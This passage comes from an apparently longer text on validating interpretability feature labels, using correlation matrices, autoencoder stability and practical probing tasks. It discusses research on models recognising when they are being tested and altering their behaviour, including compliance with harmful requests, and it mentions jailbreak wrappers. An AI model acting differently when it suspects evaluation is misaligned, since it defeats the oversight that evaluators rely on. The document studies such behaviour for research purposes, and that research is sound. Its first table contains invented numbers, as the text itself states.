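- The ablation effect is how much a relevant behaviour weakens when researchers remove the feature. The behaviours are caution peculiar to tests, replies in a benchmark's layout, and formal wording.

All the numbers in this table are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets and convergent correlations are in bold.

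| | Probe: tested | Probe: format | Probe: tone | Rating: tested | Rating: format | Rating: tone | Ablation: tested | Ablation: format | Ablation: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: tested | (0.93) | | | | | | | | |
| Probe: format | 0.81 | (0.94) | | | | | | | |
| Probe: tone | 0.32 | 0.33 | (0.91) | | | | | | |
| Rating: tested | **0.45** | 0.34 | 0.06 | (0.70) | | | | | |
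| Rating: format | 0.66 | **0.70** | 0.12 | 0.37 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Rating: tone | 0.16 | 0.16 | **0.58** | 0.08 | 0.12 | (0.75) | | | |
| Ablation: tested | **0.48** | 0.47 | 0.08 | **0.35** | 0.45 | 0.06 | (0.60) | | |
| Ablation: format | 0.52 | **0.55** | 0.10 | 0.26 | **0.53** | 0.07 | 0.48 | (0.65) | |
| Ablation: tone | 0.06 | 0.06 | **0.41** | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.41** | 0.12 | 0.12 | (0.55) |

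Measuring three constructs with three methods each gives nine measures, which form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. Nine of these pairs give convergent correlations, between measures of the same construct by different methods (3 constructs × 3 pairs of methods). Another nine give same-method correlations, between measures of different constructs (3 methods × 3 pairs of constructs). The other 18 pairs differ in both construct and method.

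The convergent correlations for "being tested" are 0.45, 0.48 and 0.35. Any of them would look respectable alone, but each is lower than a correlation with format:

- The probe score correlates 0.45 with ratings of "being tested", and 0.66 with ratings of format.
- The probe score correlates 0.48 with the effect of ablating its own feature, and 0.52 with the effect of ablating the format feature.
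- The ablation effect correlates 0.35 with ratings of "being tested", and 0.45 with ratings of format.

The label therefore fails the second criterion with every pair of methods. It also fails the third, because the "being tested" probe correlates at 0.81 with the format probe.

"Formal tone" passes all four criteria, although two of its convergent correlations are only 0.41. Its measures hardly correlate with anything else, so even modest agreement between them is informative. "Benchmark format" passes the second criterion, but its probe fails the third because the "being tested" probe behaves like a second format probe. The fourth criterion doesn't help here because "being tested" and format are the most closely related constructs in every part of the matrix, as they would be if format had contaminated both kinds of measures.

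The matrix also shows signs of method variance. Format and tone correlate 0.33 when both are measured by probes, but only 0.16 or 0.12 when one is measured by a probe and the other by a rating. Both probes may be responding to something irrelevant, such as prompt length.

The matrix does not show whether the model misclassifies formatted prompts as tests, because the raters judged the prompts and not how the model classifies them. It would help to ask the model whether each prompt is a test and add its answers as a fourth method.

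### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers correlations, so a low convergent correlation may just mean that the measures are noisy. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = *r*ₓᵧ / √(*r*ₓₓ × *r*ᵧᵧ)

The ablation effect and the ratings of "being tested" correlate 0.35, with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Correcting for unreliability raises this correlation to 0.35 / √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.54. The same correction raises the correlation between the ablation effect and the ratings of format from 0.45 to 0.45 / √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.65. The label "being tested" still fails because the ablation effect correlates more strongly with format.

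The correction can fail when measures are very noisy. If the reliabilities were 0.3 and 0.4, the same correlation of 0.35 would be corrected to 1.01, which is impossible, so such measures need improving first. The correction also doesn't remove method variance. If a probe always responds to length, that response is perfectly repeatable and counts as reliable.

More data can improve a noisy measure. The Mechanistic Validity website gives the Spearman–Brown formula for predicting how much. If researchers collect *n* times as much data, a reliability of *r* becomes

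*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Doubling the data therefore raises a reliability of 0.6 to 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. When prompts are the unit, as in the invented matrix, researchers would double the data by sampling twice as many replies to each prompt.

### Do autoencoders find the same feature twice?

To estimate reliability, researchers have to make the same measurement twice while varying something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the prompt or the examples they use to train a probe. Running a language model twice on the same prompt isn't enough, because the activations will be practically identical. For a latent, researchers can train a second autoencoder from a different random seed and check whether it finds the same feature.

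In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the random starting values. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and kept 64 active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another autoencoder if at least one latent there had a direction whose cosine similarity to the original latent's direction was 0.7 or higher.

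On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of them and about 10% of latents reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text reduced this last group only to about 8% of latents, where it levelled off.

The design of the autoencoder also affects how stable its latents are. With the standard size penalty, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, but those autoencoders reconstructed the activations less well. The number of latents may matter even more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched latents between pairs of autoencoders of the same size with different seeds. The share of latents with a match was 91.8% in autoencoders with 512 latents, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768, although the largest autoencoders also kept twice as many latents active.

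Seed agreement can also distinguish trained models from random ones when auto-interpretation scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents, those that recur across seeds, fell sharply. In the trained model, unstable latents tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them did little damage.

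An unstable latent may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents together covered much the same region of activation space across seeds. They reproduced this in artificial data with 20 true features squeezed into two dimensions. The autoencoders found the right plane but divided it differently each time, and each latent reappeared only about 25% of the time. If a "being tested" latent behaves like this, the label may suit a group of latents better than any one of them.

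None of these percentages can go straight into the matrix, because they are shares of latents and not correlations across prompts. For two directions *v* and *w*, the correlation between projections is

*r* = *v*ᵀΣ*w* / √(*v*ᵀΣ*v* × *w*ᵀΣ*w*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on those prompts. If activations varied equally and independently in every dimension, *r* would equal the cosine similarity, and a match at 0.7 would mean that the two projections shared only 49% of their variance. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so *r* can be higher or lower. A latent's activity also depends on its encoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore includes a stricter count in which both the encoder and decoder have to match. To fill in the reliability entry, researchers should find the matching latent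 and correlate the two latents' activity on the matrix's own prompts.

### Prompts, features or models

The meaning of a correlation depends on the items it is computed across. Correlations across prompts can show whether a feature is more active on prompts that fit its label, which is the relevant question when validating one feature in one model.

Correlating scores across features shows whether features that score well on one method also score well on another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were in activation space and how well the resulting direction steered. This result is useful for choosing a steering method, but any one of the 50 directions could still be labelled correctly.

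Correlations across models show whether models that score highly on one measure also score highly on another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's criteria to 56 benchmarks by comparing how the benchmarks rank models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a matrix from two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires rely on models' self-reports, so agreement between them could be partly method variance. The study separately compared the self-reports with human ratings of the models' writing.

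A relation across models need not hold within any of them. Suppose that in model A, a probe reads 1 on ordinary prompts, where 50% of replies mention being tested, and 3 on tests, where 70% do. In model B, the probe reads 5 and 7, and the rates are 10% and 30%. The two measures rise together within each model. But model A averages a reading of 2 and a rate of 60%, while model B averages 6 and 20%, so across the models the higher reading goes with the lower rate. Model B may simply have larger activations and produce fewer replies that mention being tested.

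### Choosing the rival constructs

Campbell and Fiske warn that researchers can only show that a trait differs from the others in the matrix, not from all other traits. A measure of social poise might be easy to distinguish from interest in art, but it should also be distinguishable from leadership.

The matrix for "being tested" should include the most plausible rival concepts, such as the topic of exams, suspicion of the user, and benchmark layout. It also helps to include concepts that should be unrelated, such as tone in the invented example. If measures of unrelated concepts correlate even across different methods, those methods probably have something in common.

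The prompts have to vary the concepts independently, as Devbunova's were meant to. In the usual prompts, testing and format vary together, so even ratings of the two would correlate almost perfectly.

The matrix also needs enough prompts. With 400 prompts, a correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.66 in the example is hard to attribute to chance. With 40, the standard error would be about 0.13, and chance could easily produce such a gap.

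### When two methods are nearly one

Convergence counts for little if the methods share their materials. Suppose researchers use the same average-difference direction, *v*, both as a probe and for steering. Adding α*v* to an activation changes the probe score to

*v*ᵀ(*h* + α*v*) = *v*ᵀ*h* + α‖*v*‖²

If a probe measures activations along *v* and steering adds *v* at the same layer, the probe score has to rise, whatever *v* represents. Judging steering by the model's replies avoids this circularity, but any difference in format between the test prompts and the ordinary ones still affects both the probe and the steering, so Campbell and Fiske would count the two as nearly one method.

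A study can easily end up using the same materials to build its methods and to score them. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, used 1,000 short statements for each personality trait, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. They built both probes and average-difference directions from these statements, then trained a classifier on the same statements to score the steered replies. If the statements for "agreeable" were also unusually cheerful, the directions could partly represent cheerfulness, and the classifier could score cheerful replies as more agreeable.

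Blas and colleagues also found an example of method variance. In one procedure, they asked the model whether a statement described it and supplied the answer "Yes" or "No". Probes trained on the resulting activations had perfect test accuracy for every trait, in every layer of all 14 models, which the researchers attribute to the meanings of "Yes" and "No". When the model's text contained the statement itself, probes had perfect test accuracy in only 0.60% of cases.

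Directions for different traits can also share a large component. *A balloon effect* (2026) measured how a model's activations shift when it takes on a trait, and found that 77% to 95% of the reproducible shift was common to all the traits. A researcher who studied only one trait could easily label that common part with the trait's name. Subtracting the average shift over many traits from each trait's shift would leave the part specific to that trait.

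Methods that differ more may disagree for good reason. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that change what a model reports about its risk-taking are geometrically separate from those that change its behaviour. The directions for different kinds of self-report, however, shared components. When the researchers removed the directions for all the other self-report measures at once, steering for risk disposition kept only 7% of its effect. Much of the risk-disposition direction may therefore concern how the model answers questions about itself.

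Methods can be more or less independent, and they are rarely completely so. In one study that Campbell and Fiske analyse, staff and teammates rated trainee psychologists, who also rated themselves. For assertiveness, the staff and teammate ratings correlated most strongly (0.71), but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings, so the lower correlation between self-ratings and teammate ratings (0.46) is better evidence. For features, a probe trained on contrast pairs and ratings by people who never saw those pairs are more independent than two scores from the same judge.

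### Six measures of recognising tests

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to test recognition across 37 open models. They asked the models to classify both chat transcripts and Devbunova's prompts as tests or real use. They also trained probes, reworded prompts to see how much the answers changed, and measured how much the framing of harmful requests affected a model's willingness to comply.

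Of the 15 pairs among the six measures, only one had a significant correlation. Models that were better at sorting transcripts were less sensitive to the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79, or −0.77 after adjusting for model size. If noticing a test made models change their behaviour, this correlation should have been positive. The ability to sort transcripts had a correlation of −0.18 with the ability to sort Devbunova's prompts, and of −0.11 with how well a probe worked.

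Probing and steering still worked in some of these models. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on altered versions, while the model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the alterations changed the model's answers but not its internal representation. However, the alterations only added instructions before or after the prompt and left its text unchanged, so a probe that relied on the wording could also have scored well.

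Steering at a single layer had almost no effect. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the chosen direction at three layers reduced its AUROC for sorting transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction gave 0.685. Steering along the chosen direction also changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. When the steering was reversed, the chosen and random directions had similar effects, with AUROCs of 0.601 and 0.608.

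Nayan and colleagues measured one construct, recognising tests, by six methods, and conclude that it isn't a single capability. Campbell and Fiske list this as one possible reason for measures failing to converge. The others are that neither method measures the trait, or that only one does. Their data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the study covers only one construct. A full matrix of constructs and methods would apply the same methods to rival constructs, such as recognising a benchmark's layout. Researchers could then see whether the measures agree better about other constructs, and how much the methods contribute to the results.

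Noise may also explain some of the low correlations. Only 24 of the 37 models sorted transcripts better than chance, so differences among the rest may be largely random. Each correlation used between 32 and 36 models. With 34 models, a true correlation of 0.3 would be significant only about 40% of the time. The results are good evidence against a very strong relation among all six measures, but not against a modest one.

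Correlations across models are also weak evidence of whether a feature is valid within one model. A probe might closely track a model's recognition of tests from prompt to prompt, as in models A and B above, even if models with accurate probes are no better at sorting transcripts. Someone validating a feature in Llama 3.1 8B would need to correlate these measures across prompts in that model.

### Concepts that overlap

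Real discriminant data are easier to find for other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or news). They then trained autoencoders on versions of the data that varied in how strongly positive sentiment correlated with the science domain.

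By correlational measures, the latents looked well separated. Most latents predicted only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several latents. Mueller and colleagues then took the latent most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes in the model's final layer to see which concepts changed. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = change in the target concept / sum of the changes in the other concepts

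| Model and type of autoencoder | Average selectivity, weakly correlated training data (0.1) | Average selectivity, strongly correlated training data (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, TopK | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the changes in other concepts add up to more than three times the change in the target. That sum covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense", so each changes on average by a little under half as much as the target. That is still a lot of interference between latents that looked separate. The edit was far stronger than anything in ordinary text, which may have exaggerated the interference.

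Correlated training data don't seem to be the main cause, since selectivity was often higher when the correlation was 0.9. The latents also don't interact. Each one affected several concepts by itself, and when Mueller and colleagues steered with two at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects.

The overlap between two directions can also overstate how much steering with one affects the other concept. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine similarity of 0.601, but steering with "nervous" changed carelessness by only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor substitute for measuring side effects in the model's behaviour.

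Results are harder to judge when the traits themselves ought to overlap. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) formed one cluster, and sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence formed another. In every model, cosine similarities were positive on average within clusters and negative between them. Honest assistants may really tend to be helpful, or all the directions may contain something like "good assistant", much as the raters in 1920 may have marked teachers they liked as both clever and well-spoken.

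Removing the overlap isn't always a solution. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) forced the directions for five personality traits to be at right angles, and steering became much less effective. The shared part apparently contributed to the steering effect, though that doesn't establish whether it belonged to the traits.

Low correlations between different concepts are evidence that the methods distinguish them only if the methods also agree when they measure the same concept. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) built a matrix from two text-analysis tools that profile users. The correlations between different traits were low, which the paper takes as a sign that both tools distinguish the traits. But when both tools measured the same trait, the correlations averaged only 0.06, and random scores would produce the same pattern.

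### Why not fit a statistical model?

Reading a matrix by eye seems crude, so psychologists developed factor models that estimate how much of each score comes from the trait and how much from the method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version closest to Campbell and Fiske's ideas often fails to produce an answer, or gives negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable but restrict the form method effects can take, and experts disagree about which version to use.

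A simplified case shows why the model struggles. Suppose every score has the same share of trait variance, *a*, and of method variance, *b*. Let *t* be the correlation between any two traits and *m* the correlation between any two methods. The model then predicts:

convergent correlation = *a* + *bm*

same-method correlation = *at* + *b*

correlation sharing neither = *at* + *bm*

If the observed values are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, there are three equations for four unknowns. Both of these solutions fit perfectly:

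| Trait share of the variance | Correlation between traits | Method share of the variance | Correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

The same data could therefore come from unrelated traits measured by overlapping methods, or from overlapping traits measured by unrelated methods. Real scores have unequal shares, which provide more information, but the estimates can still be unstable if the shares are nearly equal. Campbell and Fiske's comparison avoids this problem because the convergent correlation minus the correlation between scores that share neither trait nor method is *a*(1 − *t*), which is 0.30 in both solutions.

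Marsh and colleagues make the same comparisons, but they estimate each combination of trait and method from several indicators, which removes random error from the correlations. They then test whether the differences between groups of correlations are larger than chance would produce. They demonstrate this approach with data from 18,047 students on five constructs, such as interest and achievement, in each of five school subjects. For a feature, several paraphrases of each prompt could serve as indicators.

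Another guideline is that the average same-method correlation should be similar for every method. In the invented matrix, this average is 0.49 for probes, 0.19 for ratings and 0.24 for ablation, so the probes are the most suspect.

In the students' data, school subjects take the place of methods, and Marsh and colleagues treat differences between subjects as meaningful in their own right. A model's layers could also take the place of methods. If a "being tested" feature behaves differently in layers 10 and 20, the difference might be a fault in the measurement, or the model might use the information differently at different stages of producing a reply.

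### Is intervention better than correlation?

A table of correlations may seem second best to editing features directly. In support of this view, Mueller and colleagues found that latents that looked separate by correlational measures still interfered with one another when steered. Guo and colleagues also proved that scores from natural prompts can't generally determine what an edit will do.

The matrix can miss a strong causal effect. Suppose ablating the "being tested" feature reduces the model's caution by 20 percentage points on every prompt. Because the effect doesn't vary across prompts, it can't correlate with any other measure.

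Intervening on one feature and measuring one outcome has the same weakness as a single probe score, because a neighbouring concept might give the same result. Researchers therefore have to edit several features and measure several outcomes. Mueller and colleagues' selectivity score compares those effects in the way that Campbell and Fiske compare correlations. Method variance remains a concern. If every edit is too strong, or one biased judge scores every outcome, many features may appear to have similar effects.

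To test a claim about control, researchers can therefore keep the same design but replace the correlations with effect sizes. In the smallest useful version, they ablate "being tested" and "benchmark format" separately, and each time measure the model's caution and the layout of its replies. If ablating "benchmark format" reduces caution as much as ablating "being tested" does, the effect on caution is no reason to prefer the label "being tested".

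## What success or failure on a practical task shows

Every score discussed so far depends on someone's view of what a feature should respond to or change. Some researchers prefer to judge features by how well they work on practical tasks. If a feature labelled "harmful intent" filters harmful requests better than the alternatives, people can use it whatever they think of the label. It is harder to tell from that success, or from a failure, whether the label is correct.

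### The case for practical tasks

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) argues that the field should judge its work partly by what it lets people do. It calls interpretability research actionable if the insights inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. A paper scores low if it only says that its findings "could inform safety research", and high if it specifies an action exactly and shows that the action works. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also calls for comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, because comparing a method only with other interpretability methods grades it "on a curve".

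Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has argued since December 2025 for a similar approach, known as pragmatic interpretability. Researchers pick a goal that matters, such as catching a model that deceives its developers, and then a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first. The team argues largely from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few active latents. But nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, and the team thinks it learned far more by trying to use autoencoders for specific tasks.

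The best reason for this approach is that nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses. Without one to check against, people can accept a plausible description for a long time, whereas they can easily see when a filter misses harmful requests. The approach is also compatible with work on understanding. A proxy task can be as simple as predicting what an edit will do and then making the edit, so the predictions in Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network would qualify.

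### Goodhart's law and Galileo's telescope

One objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose a company rewards its researchers for finding features that separate the usual test prompts from ordinary requests. The best-scoring feature will probably detect benchmark format, and another year of effort will make it better at detecting that format.

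Pragmatists accept this danger and use the word "proxy" as a reminder of it. They advise researchers to look for flaws in their own proxy tasks and replace any that drift away from the goal. This is good advice, but following it requires researchers to notice when, for example, a "being tested" detector has become a format detector. For that, they need the kind of evidence about meaning that the practical task was supposed to make unnecessary.

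Another objection is that understanding can be valuable long before anyone has a use for it. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argues this using the history of the telescope. In 1609 Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass and showed it to the Venetian Senate. The senators could see ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. He then used it to look at the sky, which had no obvious practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau revised the essay after a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing a serious question about the solar system, and it now defends curiosity with a purpose rather than idle curiosity.

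Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't expect every project to be useful immediately. Nanda's team suggests following curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that the new insight makes possible. The team expects researchers to do plenty of curiosity-driven work anyway, because they enjoy it. Its members disagree about how much of the field should work that way.

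The telescope story supports both sides. Jupiter's moons were real even though no merchant could profit from them, so a true finding may fail every practical test available at the time. But the ships Galileo saw through the telescope eventually reached the harbour, where anybody could check what he had seen, and that was a reason to take the telescope seriously when it showed something nobody could check.

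### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known practical test of sparse autoencoders in 2025. They wanted to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts than a probe that can use the whole activation.

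The experiment used layer 20 of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter chat model. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are wrappers meant to trick a model into complying. They also wrapped some harmful-looking text in innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. The unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different innocent instructions. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

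An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training set. A probe that used about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had hoped it would do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

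The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without the autoencoder, the linear probe might have learned to rely on those differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

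### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task might happen to suit linear probes, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on this study, so the two results don't come from wholly separate groups.

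*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing* compared autoencoder probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. To keep lucky test results from deciding the winner, it used only validation data to choose a method for each dataset. It then compared test scores with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

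They then looked for conditions in which autoencoders might have an edge:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding autoencoder probes |
| Unequal classes | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
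| Changed prompts | Eight datasets with changes such as translation or altered names | Autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression |

An earlier study had reported a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce one. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, autoencoder probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could also use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline could also use the whole prompt, the figure fell to 8.7%.

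One apparent failure was partly due to the labels used for scoring. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. When the researchers read sentences on which the latent and the labels disagreed, the latent often seemed to be right. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent clearly beat logistic regression. But its overall accuracy against the models' votes was about the same as logistic regression's, so it must have done worse on the remaining sentences.

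### Making a model answer in another language

*CLaS-Bench* is a later test of control rather than detection. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) has 70 questions in 32 languages and measures whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. One program identifies the language of each answer and a language model judges its relevance. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with each method at its best settings:

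| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direction from average activations in each language | 84.5 |
| Editing neurons that respond to particular languages | 80.1 |
| Asking for the language in the prompt, in English | 67.7 |
| Direction from a trained probe | 48.6 |
| Direction from average latent values in each language | 42.3 |

The probes classified languages with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but their directions steered poorly. Steering scores also varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Plain directions scored 97.6 for Chinese but 15.6 for Maltese, where simply asking scored 68.7. Autoencoder directions scored 85.4 for Chinese and 10.0 for Japanese.

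*CLaS-Bench* suggests reconstruction error as one reason for the autoencoders' low score, and gaps in their training data as another. The first needs some care, because the method adds the error back after each edit. But reconstruction error can also affect the steering direction itself. Since *h* = *b* + *Dz* + *e*, where *e* is that error, the average difference between two languages is

Δ*h* = *D*Δ*z* + Δ*e*

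The plain method steers with all of Δ*h*, while the autoencoder method uses only *D*Δ*z*. If the autoencoder's errors differ systematically between French and English, their difference, Δ*e*, contains information about language that *D*Δ*z* leaves out.

The gap of 42.2 points can't be attributed to that alone. Autoencoders were available for only five layers, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the best settings for the two methods were at different layers. The experiment gives a practical reason to try plain directions first, but it provides very little evidence about whether the label "French" fits any particular latent, because the method combined all the latents.

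### When an accurate feature loses

A feature can mean exactly what its label says and still score lower than a classifier trained for the task. Suppose researchers have 500 test prompts and 500 ordinary ones, and the model recognises 400 of the test prompts but mistakes 25 of the ordinary ones for tests. A feature that perfectly tracks which prompts the model treats as tests will classify 400 + 475 = 875 of the 1,000 prompts correctly, or 87.5%.

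Now suppose a trained probe flags 490 of the tests and 20 of the ordinary requests, perhaps by using the tests' format. It is 97% accurate, much better than the feature. But its flags must differ from the model's own recognition on at least 90 of the tests and 5 of the ordinary requests, so it can match that recognition on at most 90.5% of prompts, while the feature matches it on all of them. A developer should therefore use the probe to sort prompts, but the feature to find out which ones the model recognizes as tests.

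A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that the autoencoder might have learned "schmarmful intent", a joking name for a concept of the model's own that nearly matches what is labelled harmful in the datasets. A latent for that concept would match the labels less accurately than a probe trained on them, but it might predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter proposed testing whether latents could predict if the model would refuse a request.

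Smith and colleagues list several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or it may depend too much on the opinions of whoever labelled the data. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some. It may also have learned accidental cues just as cleanly as relevant ones, which would remove the reason to expect a few latents to generalise better. Only some of these explanations count against autoencoders, and none shows that a given latent has the wrong label.

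### What did the DeepMind result refute?

In the comments on the post, Nanda argued that people had hoped autoencoders would do three things: find concepts nobody was looking for, represent them crisply, and break activations down completely. He thought the experiment tested the second and third, because a probe built on autoencoders should have done better if they produced a complete and crisp set of concepts.

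Sam Marks disagreed. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, even a perfect autoencoder, with every latent understandable and nothing missing, might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. Marks also thought the result should lower people's expectations of interpretability in general. He doesn't count a linear probe as an interpretability method when researchers use it only to classify, without examining its direction.

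Nanda answered that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and known faults such as missing features, and that this experiment was only part of the evidence. He would have been content if the autoencoders had come close. The size of the gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the autoencoders were poor.

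Marks is right about the probes limited to a few latents, but his objection doesn't apply to another result in the post. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's entire reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar test prompts, their AUROC was only 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations, but on unfamiliar ones it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained autoencoder. The reconstruction had therefore lost or distorted something that helped the probe generalise, which is evidence of a fault in these autoencoders.

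### Looking for what nobody expected

In the same exchange, Tom McGrath defended unsupervised methods, which look for structure without being told what to find, as the only way to learn something new. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must have already thought of the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) for the similar view that autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. The question-mark latent is a small example, since nobody had thought to train a probe for question marks.

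Using autoencoders for discovery also requires a baseline. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation, so autoencoders had less of an advantage than they first thought. Autoencoders may still be more convenient, since their latents come with descriptions and can reveal several faults in the data separately.

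A label used for discovery only has to suggest where to look. If "question marks" had been the wrong description, the researchers would have spent an afternoon searching the dataset and found nothing.

### What a win shows

Practical success is even weaker evidence for a label when the task doesn't depend on the label being correct. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that uses a feature labelled "harmful intent" flags 90 of the harmful requests and 99 of the harmless ones. The company can decide from these numbers whether the filter is worth having, and they would stay the same if somebody later found that the feature responds to imperative verbs.

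Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picks out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description is "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone could use the latent to find Italian places even though this description is false.

A feature's label matters once people apply the feature to cases they haven't tested. Another latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected that phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate at all on the French phrase. The English error rate was accurate, but a user who trusted the label would have expected the filter to work in French.

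Lamsiyah and colleagues describe several positive results from 2026 that also don't settle whether the features' labels are correct. In LangSAE, researchers used an autoencoder to remove information about language from the numerical summaries that a search system compares, so that it could match texts on meaning across languages. The aim in *CLaS-Bench* is to strengthen that same information, so a feature's usefulness can change from one task to the next while what it represents stays the same. LatDefuse can repair answers spoiled by distracting documents, but the researchers supply the correct answer that its edits aim for. In a third case, edits based on sentiment features improved a classification score by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another, so testing only the first template would have made the features look much more useful.

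So what matters is whether the people using a feature can check the result without relying on its name:

| Use | How people can check it | Does the label have to be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests | Count errors on similar requests | No, unless the requests change |
| Make the model answer in German | Read the answers | No |
| Look for faults in a dataset | Inspect the dataset | No |
| Remove gender from a classifier when gender and profession always go together in the data | The available data can't separate them | Yes |
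| Estimate how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test | Wait and see what it does in real use | Yes |
| Explain why a model behaved well | No direct check | Yes |

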